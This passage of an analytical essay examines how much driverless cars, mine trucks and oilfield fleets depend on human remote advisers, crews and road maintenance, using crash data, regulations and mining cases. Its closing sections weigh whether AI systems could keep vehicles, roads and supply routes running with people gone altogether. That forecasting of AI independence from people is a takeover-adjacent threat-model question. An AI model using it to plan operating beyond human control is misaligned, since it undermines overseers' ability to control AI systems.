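If companies hired people for a job before any rule required it, the rule can't be the whole reason the job exists. Texas is a better place than California to test this for remote advisers, because California has required a link to a remote operator since 2018. Texas's 2017 law on driverless vehicles did not require remote staff, yet Aurora had remote specialists working there by February 2026. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported on the state's newer law that June.

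Emergency hotlines and roadside crews also existed before the law required them. Waymo had a hotline for first responders during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, about six months before California's requirement took effect, and was already sending crews to stranded cars. Waymo told reporters that it already follows many of the measures in Mullin's bill, and San Francisco's fire chief said that many were in use locally. *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that the driverless-truck company chose assistants based in the United States. The California law signed a month later does not require assistants to be based there.

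This history shows that the companies had their own reasons for using human support, but not that they needed it. They may have expected the rules, since AB 1777 passed almost two years before its hotline requirement began. They may also have wanted to reassure the officials who decide on permits, or people may have been the cheapest way to do the work.

A rule can also address a real need and remain in force after the need is gone. A stopped car that blocks a fire engine is dangerous, and today a person often has to move it. But SB 1246 defines a technician as a "natural person", so sending a robot would not satisfy the duty to send a technician, even if the robot cleared the road in five minutes. The table compares the main duties on both points.

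| Duty | Did companies use people for it before the rule? | Could a machine legally take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Advising cars in California | Yes, in other states | Yes, if the car no longer needs a remote assistant |
| Answering emergency crews in California | Yes | No |
| Going to a stuck car in California, from 2028 | Yes | No |
| Approving certain manoeuvres in Germany | Companies elsewhere use people for similar decisions | No |
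| Setting out warning triangles in the United States | Yes, the truck's driver | Beacons can replace the triangles under a waiver |

### How much this changes the headcount

Counts of support staff overstate a fleet's technical dependence on people by the number of jobs that exist only because the law requires them. For Waymo in February 2026, that number was probably small. No American rule described here set a ratio of cars to remote agents, of whom Waymo had 70, and none required the much larger workforce that charges, cleans and repairs its cars. In principle, a company could meet California's 30-second rule with one person on duty at all times, which takes a little over four full-time employees, though it would need more to handle several calls at once.

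The share of human support that exists because the law requires it could be much larger elsewhere. China's former rule of about one operator for every three vehicles may have created most of the remote jobs at companies whose software needed less help than that, and a strict ratio in Washington would do the same. Forecasts of whether AI systems could run without people should exclude these jobs, because nobody would be there to enforce the rules.

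From 2028, SB 1246 will require companies to report stuck vehicles and technicians' response times to the DMV every quarter, and will require the DMV to publish summary statistics for each company. These could be the first regular public figures on how often driverless cars in California need someone to come out. But the number of dispatches will overstate that need, because companies will have to send a technician as soon as they learn that a car is immobilised, and many cars may drive off before the technician arrives. During the 2025 power cut, more than 96% of Waymo's long stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

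## Would roads without human traffic be easier for an AI to drive on?

Roads without human traffic ought to be easier for an AI to drive on, provided people still keep them fit to drive on. The driving software would have no pedestrians or human drivers to predict, which ought to remove much of the need for remote advice. A stopped car would also hold no one up, which is lawmakers' main worry about stuck vehicles.

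### Who causes the crashes and the stops

Other road users run into Waymo's cars far more often than Waymo's cars run into them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and injured someone or set off an airbag. In 72 of them (92%), someone ran into the Waymo. Another vehicle hit it from behind in 48 of these, and the other 24 were different kinds of collision, such as someone turning across its path. Of the remaining six crashes, two involved no contact with the Waymo, and fault was mixed or unclear in four.

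The 92% slightly overstates other people's share of the blame, because at least one of the cars had stopped in a no-stopping zone and a couple may have braked for no good reason. Waymo also wrote the crash reports. But an earlier review, Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, showed a similar pattern, with human drivers rear-ending the Waymo in 17 of the 25 worst crashes and running a red light in three more. Traffic made up entirely of such cars would probably crash much less, since IIHS, an insurers' research group, found that Waymo's cars have 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

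The 78 crashes happened over what was probably more than 100 million miles, and none was a Waymo simply driving into a wall, a pole or a ditch. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* miles, its true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here means less than once per 33 million miles. A car driving 190 miles a day would need about 480 years to cover that distance, so on well-kept roads with no one else on them, serious crashes would hardly ever take a car out of service.

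Stops matter more than crashes for human support, but there is much less evidence about them. No company publishes what share of its cars' stops or requests for advice people cause. California requires companies to explain each disengagement during tests with a driver on board, but the companies describe the causes in their own words, and test drives differ from driverless service.

Tandon and colleagues' table of stopping incidents and related failures has eleven entries. Six involve police, emergency crews or an injured pedestrian, one involves severe weather, one involves both emergency scenes and downed wires, and three have no stated cause. The table is a poor guide to how often each cause occurs, because officials and reporters noticed these incidents only because the vehicles got in someone's way. Motional's figures don't separate the causes, since an "unusual stationary obstacle"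 could be a double-parked van or a fallen branch.

### A race without traffic and a race with it

DARPA, the American military's research agency, held two races that offer a rough comparison. In October 2005 it sent 23 driverless vehicles over 132 miles of desert in Nevada. Teams received the route as a list of coordinates two hours before the start. DARPA kept other traffic off the course and paused a vehicle when another needed to overtake it. Five vehicles finished, one of them outside the ten-hour limit. Stanford's car won at an average of 19 miles an hour, after the early leader's engine began losing power.

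In November 2007 DARPA moved its contest to a disused air base in California, where the driverless vehicles had to cover about 60 miles of streets among roughly 50 cars with professional drivers. They had to take turns at four-way stops, merge, and judge gaps in oncoming traffic. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon's car won with an average speed of about 14 miles an hour.

A larger share of vehicles finished the race with traffic, 55% against 22%. The teams in that race had two more years of experience, and DARPA had eliminated more of the weaker ones beforehand, so traffic may still have made driving harder. But 18 vehicles failed to finish the empty course in 2005, so the absence of traffic was clearly not enough to make driving easy at the time.

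The years after 2007 are better evidence that people are what makes driving hard for an AI. The mock city had no pedestrians or cyclists, and its drivers were professionals who followed the rules. Google hired several leading engineers from the races and began the project that became Waymo in 2009, but it did not open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. Some of that time was spent on predicting what people would do, but much of it was spent on proving that the cars were safe enough to carry passengers, which the races had not required.

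### Junctions without traffic lights

If every vehicle were automated, software would no longer have to guess what other drivers intend. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, worked out what this could mean for junctions in *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004). Their design has no traffic lights. A computer at the junction divides the road surface into a grid of small tiles and takes reservations:

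1. An approaching car sends its size, speed, lane and expected time of arrival.
2. The computer simulates the car's path and lists which tiles it would occupy at each moment.
3. If another car has already reserved any of those tiles for the same moment, the computer refuses, and the car slows down and tries again.
4. Otherwise the computer reserves the tiles, and the car crosses as it promised.

Cars from different directions can then pass through gaps of about a second, which no human driver would dare to use. In Dresner and Stone's simulations, traffic lights added 200 to 300 times as much delay to each trip as the reservation system did. If lights delayed the average car by 15 seconds, reservations would delay it by less than a tenth of a second. The first version left out turning, but Dresner and Stone later added it, along with a way to admit human drivers. Those drivers still needed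 lights, and the computer had to keep more of the junction clear for them because they couldn't commit to an exact path. As the share of human drivers grew, the system's advantage shrank.

On nearly empty roads, the main benefit is that cars exchange facts they would otherwise have to predict, which removes one of the main sources of uncertainty. The time saved matters little. But someone has to build this coordination. Waymo's cars are all automated and belong to one company, yet they still jam one another in the depots because nobody has given them a way to agree on who moves first. A reservation system also needs power, a radio link and someone or something to repair it. Dresner and Stone later studied breakdowns inside the junction and found that one failed car could involve many others unless the computer warned them at once.

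### Taking a chance when nobody can get hurt

Suppose a car can't tell whether the dark shape ahead is a plastic bag or a lump of concrete. It can wait for help or carry on. Carrying on makes sense if

*p* < *W* / *L*

where *p* is the chance that the obstacle is real, *W* is the cost of waiting and *L* is the loss if the car hits it. Say that waiting costs $100. If a wrong guess could kill someone, which economists typically value at $10 million or more, the car should accept a risk of at most 1 in 100,000. If a wrong guess could only wreck a $100,000 car, it can accept 1 in 1,000. On an empty road the car can therefore take a hundred times as much risk, and many scenes that now make it stop would no longer do so.

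Waiting is also much worse for a fleet with no one to rescue it. A car that stops permanently is as much a loss as a wrecked one, so almost any chance of getting through is worth taking, unless the obstacle will go away by itself, as snow does. If nine in ten of the cars that would otherwise get stranded forced their way through, an abandoned fleet would last about ten times as long.

Some of Waymo's worst stops would be easy to avoid under such a rule. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp with no shoulder. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Waymo was already testing other cars on freeways. With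 no one else on the road, the car could have continued to the next exit at little risk.

People also make it hard to know what to do after a collision. If someone is under the wheels, the software has to decide whether to move or stay put, a choice it wouldn't otherwise face. In 2023 a Cruise car stopped on top of a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It should have stayed put, but it pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. In November 2025 a Waymo in Arizona ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, and stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes when it should have moved.

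A lower safety standard would help only so much, however. Cars built for today's streets would keep stopping until engineers wrote and tested rules that let them take more risks. Those rules would help when it is unclear whether something blocks the road, but not when the road is actually impassable, for example because it has washed out.

### Mines, ports and oilfields

Some people in the industry have long wanted to simplify the road as well as improve the software. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who invested in self-driving cars, asked pedestrians in 2018 to "please be lawful and please be considerate". An UnHerd essay discussing his remark proposed fenced lanes for driverless buses, which could then run before software can handle a whole city. Mines, ports and oilfields have simplified their roads the most, because one company decides who may enter.

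Surface mines have the largest fleets. Mining Technology reported that the number of driverless haul trucks rose from 2,080 in July 2024 to 3,832 in July 2025, and forecast close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 by July 2026, passing that forecast more than four years early, though its count includes trucks equipped for driverless work that may not yet be doing it. China accounts for about 95% of the growth since July 2025, rising from 2,090 trucks to 3,843.

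Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, has converted 78 trucks to run autonomously. By January 2026 they had moved 300 million tonnes in 1.2 million trips and driven 7 million kilometres, according to *LinkOA delivers at scale* (2026) by Epiroc, the company that automated them. An average trip was therefore about 6 kilometres, with a load of around 250 tonnes. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reported that the total had passed 500 million tonnes by November, so each truck had averaged more than 30 such loads a day since January.

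Langford writes in the trade magazine *Skillings* that driverless trucks are 15 to 25% more productive than trucks with drivers, partly because they drive more smoothly. They also don't stop for meals or shift changes, so only part of the gain can come from having fewer people on the road. Ports have done less well. McKinsey reported in 2018 that automated container terminals had cut operating costs by 15 to 35% but handled 7 to 15% less than conventional ones. At a terminal in Rotterdam, driverless vehicles have carried containers between the quay and the yard since 1993, inside an area closed to people on foot.

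Mines with driverless trucks have people in them too. Roy Hill planned in 2023 to run 96 driverless trucks among more than 200 modified support vehicles, according to KHL's *Epiroc wins order for world’s largest single autonomous mine*. People drive most vehicles of this kind, such as graders, bulldozers and service trucks. Construction Equipment's *Roy Hill Mine Reaches Full Autonomous Conversion* describes haul trucks that follow a virtual map and communicate with these vehicles and with an operations centre 1,100 kilometres away in Perth. The mine has made its remaining human drivers easy to predict by having their vehicles report where they are, which a city can't do with pedestrians.

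Kodiak's trucks in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico, are closer to ordinary road vehicles. They carry sand to wells for Atlas Energy Solutions, mostly over private roads. Atlas had 10 of them at the end of September 2025 (Kodiak, 2025) and 37 a year later (Wallace, *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, 2026). Kodiak expects 100 by mid-2027. CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026) reported that the 37 trucks had worked about 58,000 paid hours without a driver.

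The oilfield roads Kodiak's driverless trucks use in the Permian Basin are easier than a motorway, but they carry other traffic too. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Atlas Expands Kodiak Driverless Truck Fleet in Permian Basin* (2026) shows one of the trucks among conventional vehicles on one of 15 routes. Before the service began, an Atlas executive said in Trucks, Parts, Service's *Kodiak makes first driverless haul on Texas oilfield* that traffic averaged under 20 miles an hour. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a truck doing 65 needs more than ten times the braking distance of one doing 20. Kodiak began driverless deliveries there in December 2024, but nearly two years later it was still completing the safety case for its first driverless service on a Texas interstate.

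The ground often causes trouble for the trucks in the oilfield. In *America needs autonomous trucks. Here's why*, an article on Kodiak's website, Bigelow mentions potholes, puddles, ditches, dust storms and flash floods. Better software can deal with some of these. Bigelow writes that Kodiak has used its oilfield experience to refine how the trucks handle certain ground-level hazards, but gives no figure for how often they still need help.

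In all these places the driver went and other people stayed.

| Site | Work that machines took over | Work that people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Surface mines | Driving haul trucks and, at one mine, the truck that waters the roads | Control rooms, dispatch, repairs, most support vehicles |
| Rio Tinto's iron ore railway | Driving trains between mines and ports | Shunting and recovering trains |
| Container terminals | Driving between quay and yard | Securing containers on ships, repairs |
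| Permian oilfield | Driving sand trucks | Remote command centre, field crews |

A truck that runs day and night needs a little over four full-time drivers, so 78 such trucks would need about 330. Mining companies seldom publish how many controllers and mechanics replace those drivers, so there is no reliable total for staff per truck. Brunel, a recruitment firm, says demand is growing for controllers, dispatchers, maintenance specialists and data analysts, though it earns money by filling such posts. Evans, in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, also describes mines retraining workers for new roles.

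The railway is the most telling case because its trains run on a private line with hardly anyone in the way. Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* reports that Rio Tinto still planned to keep enough drivers for shunting and recovery. Removing people from the route eliminated most of the driving jobs, but people were still needed to recover broken-down trains.

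### What people do for the road itself

Road users cause many of the problems that stop a driverless car, but other people solve many of the problems that weather and the ground would otherwise cause. They sweep up debris, plough snow, cut back trees, unblock drains, repair signals and tow away wrecks. Drivers report hazards, and crews come to deal with them. Fleets benefit from this work without paying for it directly, so counts of support staff don't include the people who do it.

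The causes of trouble therefore behave differently depending on which people have gone.

| Reason a vehicle stops or requests help | People stay off the roads but maintain them | People are gone altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Police directing traffic, school buses, double-parked vans | Ends | Ends |
| Roadworks | Continue | No new ones, but half-finished ones stay |
| Dark traffic signals | Crews repair them | Permanent, but harmless if the cars can take turns |
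| Fallen branches, snow, floods | Crews clear them | Snow and water may go, the rest builds up |
| A broken-down vehicle in the lane | A crew tows it | Stays |

Some causes are hard to classify as either human or physical. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2016 that debris had contributed to more than 200,000 American crashes over four years, and that about two-thirds of these resulted from parts or loads falling off vehicles. A mattress on the motorway is a physical obstacle, but it is there because someone tied it down badly. With fewer people driving, there would be less debris of this kind.

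Removing people from the roads immediately ends the requests for help that people cause, but lets the physical causes grow. If people cause a share *s* of all requests, the rate of requests first falls to 1 − *s* of its original level. If the physical causes then grow by a fraction *g* each year, the rate returns to its original level after *t* years, where (1 + *g*)<sup>*t*</sup> = 1 / (1 − *s*). Nobody has published *s* or measured *g*, so the next table uses several values.

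| Share of requests that people cause | Physical causes grow 20% a year | 50% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 75% | 7.6 years | 3.4 years | 2 years |
| 90% | 12.6 years | 5.7 years | 3.3 years |

Even if people cause nine requests in ten, an unmaintained road could be as troublesome within a few years as today's roads are. The growth would be uneven, because a dry summer might change very little, while one ice storm could bring down more branches in a night than fell in the previous year.

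### Stalled cars and unfamiliar streets

When a driverless car breaks down today, someone takes it away. In March 2026, according to a passenger's account in Understanding AI, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its operating domain because of construction and stopped diagonally across a motorway ramp. Other cars swerved round it for 45 minutes until a tow truck came. Without the tow truck, the car would have stayed there and made the ramp difficult or impossible to use.

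On an ordinary street grid, cars that break down for good would matter less than one might expect, because each car can do so only once. If 1% of a fleet of 3,000 broke down where nothing could pass, there would be 30 blockages across more than a dozen cities, and other cars could usually find another way.

If a depot has only one gate, a single stranded car can block all the others from entering. Suppose each depot serves 300 cars, and one stranding in 300 happens in the gateway. By the time half the cars are stranded, there is a 39% chance that at least one is blocking the gate, so the rest can't get in to charge. An owner could reduce this risk by adding a second entrance or a heavy vehicle that pushes stranded cars aside, which is much easier for a machine than towing them without damage.

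Driving software might also do worse on empty roads because engineers trained it on busy ones, where it may have learned to rely on clues from other vehicles. For example, tyre tracks show where the lane is when snow hides the lines, and when a car ahead swerves, there is probably something to avoid.

Waymo's cars already encounter empty streets when they drive at night. Streets with grass growing over the kerb and saplings in the gutter would be harder, especially for a car that finds its position by matching kerbs and poles to a stored map. Animals would also become more common, as wolves, elk and boar have in the evacuated land around Chernobyl. In one of the 78 serious crashes, a Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes after a dog entered the road, and another vehicle then hit the Waymo from behind. That collision could not happen on a road with no other traffic.

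A fleet could adapt if something retrained its software on recordings of the changing streets. The streets would change gradually, and thousands of cars would record the change. But if the software stayed as people had left it, the streets would slowly become less like the conditions in which engineers had tested it.

### If people stay off the roads but still maintain them

In this case the roads become easier within days. Police officers, school buses and impatient drivers disappear, along with nearly all the serious crashes, and crews still clear whatever the weather brings down. The crews have to use the roads too, but their few thousand maintenance vehicles can carry transmitters and follow agreed rules, as vehicles in a mine do.

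The gains would grow over months, because companies could rewrite software designed around human road users. They could drop the confirmation requests that overwhelmed Waymo's agents during the San Francisco power cut, let cars take more risks when unsure whether something is an obstacle, and have them reserve slots at busy junctions. Companies could also use some of the gains to drive faster, but speed makes every remaining problem harder, so a cautious company would keep its vehicles slow at first.

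Mines suggest that such an arrangement can last for years. Komatsu has run driverless haul trucks commercially since 2008, and Rollins, also in *Skillings*, reports that the company put its thousandth into service in April 2026 and that its trucks have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes. Caterpillar's *Milestone* describes driverless trucks spreading from mines with more than 70 trucks to mines with fewer than 15. All of these fleets still need mechanics and recovery crews, so clear roads make remote advice much rarer but don't make a fleet independent of people.

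### If people are gone altogether

Without power and working depots, an electric fleet would stop within a day or two. The state of the roads would matter only if machines had taken over charging and repair and kept the electricity on.

In the first days, road conditions would depend largely on how people left. If they had parked their cars first, driving would be easier than it has ever been. If they had vanished in the middle of a weekday, millions of vehicles left in the lanes would make many streets impassable.

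Over months, the weather would make some roads unusable. Leaves would block the drains, heavy rain would flood the underpasses, and no one would plough the snow. A fleet in Phoenix would lose fewer roads in its first winter than one in Chicago. Most main roads would probably stay usable for a car allowed to drive round a branch or over a verge, so for several months driving might well be easier overall without traffic, despite the lack of maintenance.

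After some years, roads without human traffic would not be easier for an AI to drive on, because they would deteriorate. Water gets into cracks in the surface, freezes and widens them, and plants root in the gaps. A blocked culvert can wash out a whole road in one storm. Alan Weisman, in *The World Without Us* (2007), describes how pumps keep about 13 million gallons of water a day out of New York's subway. Without them, the tunnels would flood within days, and within about twenty years the steel columns that hold up some of the streets above would corrode and give way.

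If the vehicles were taxis, they would do little of the damage to the roads. The wear an axle causes rises with roughly the fourth power of its load, so a truck axle carrying 9 tonnes does about 6,500 times as much damage as a car axle carrying 1 tonne. But AI systems would need trucks if they had to supply their own factories and power plants, and those trucks would wear out the roads they drove on.

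But AI systems in that position would need only a limited number of routes between mines, plants and ports, and could abandon all other roads, including the streets of San Francisco. The average trip at Roy Hill is 6 kilometres, and Kodiak's trucks already drive on dirt roads that a taxi could not use. Machines could keep a small network open if they could grade it, clear it and repair it after floods. So far they have taken over little of that work. A driverless truck waters the haul roads at Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri mine to keep the dust down, but human crews still rebuild haul roads after washouts.
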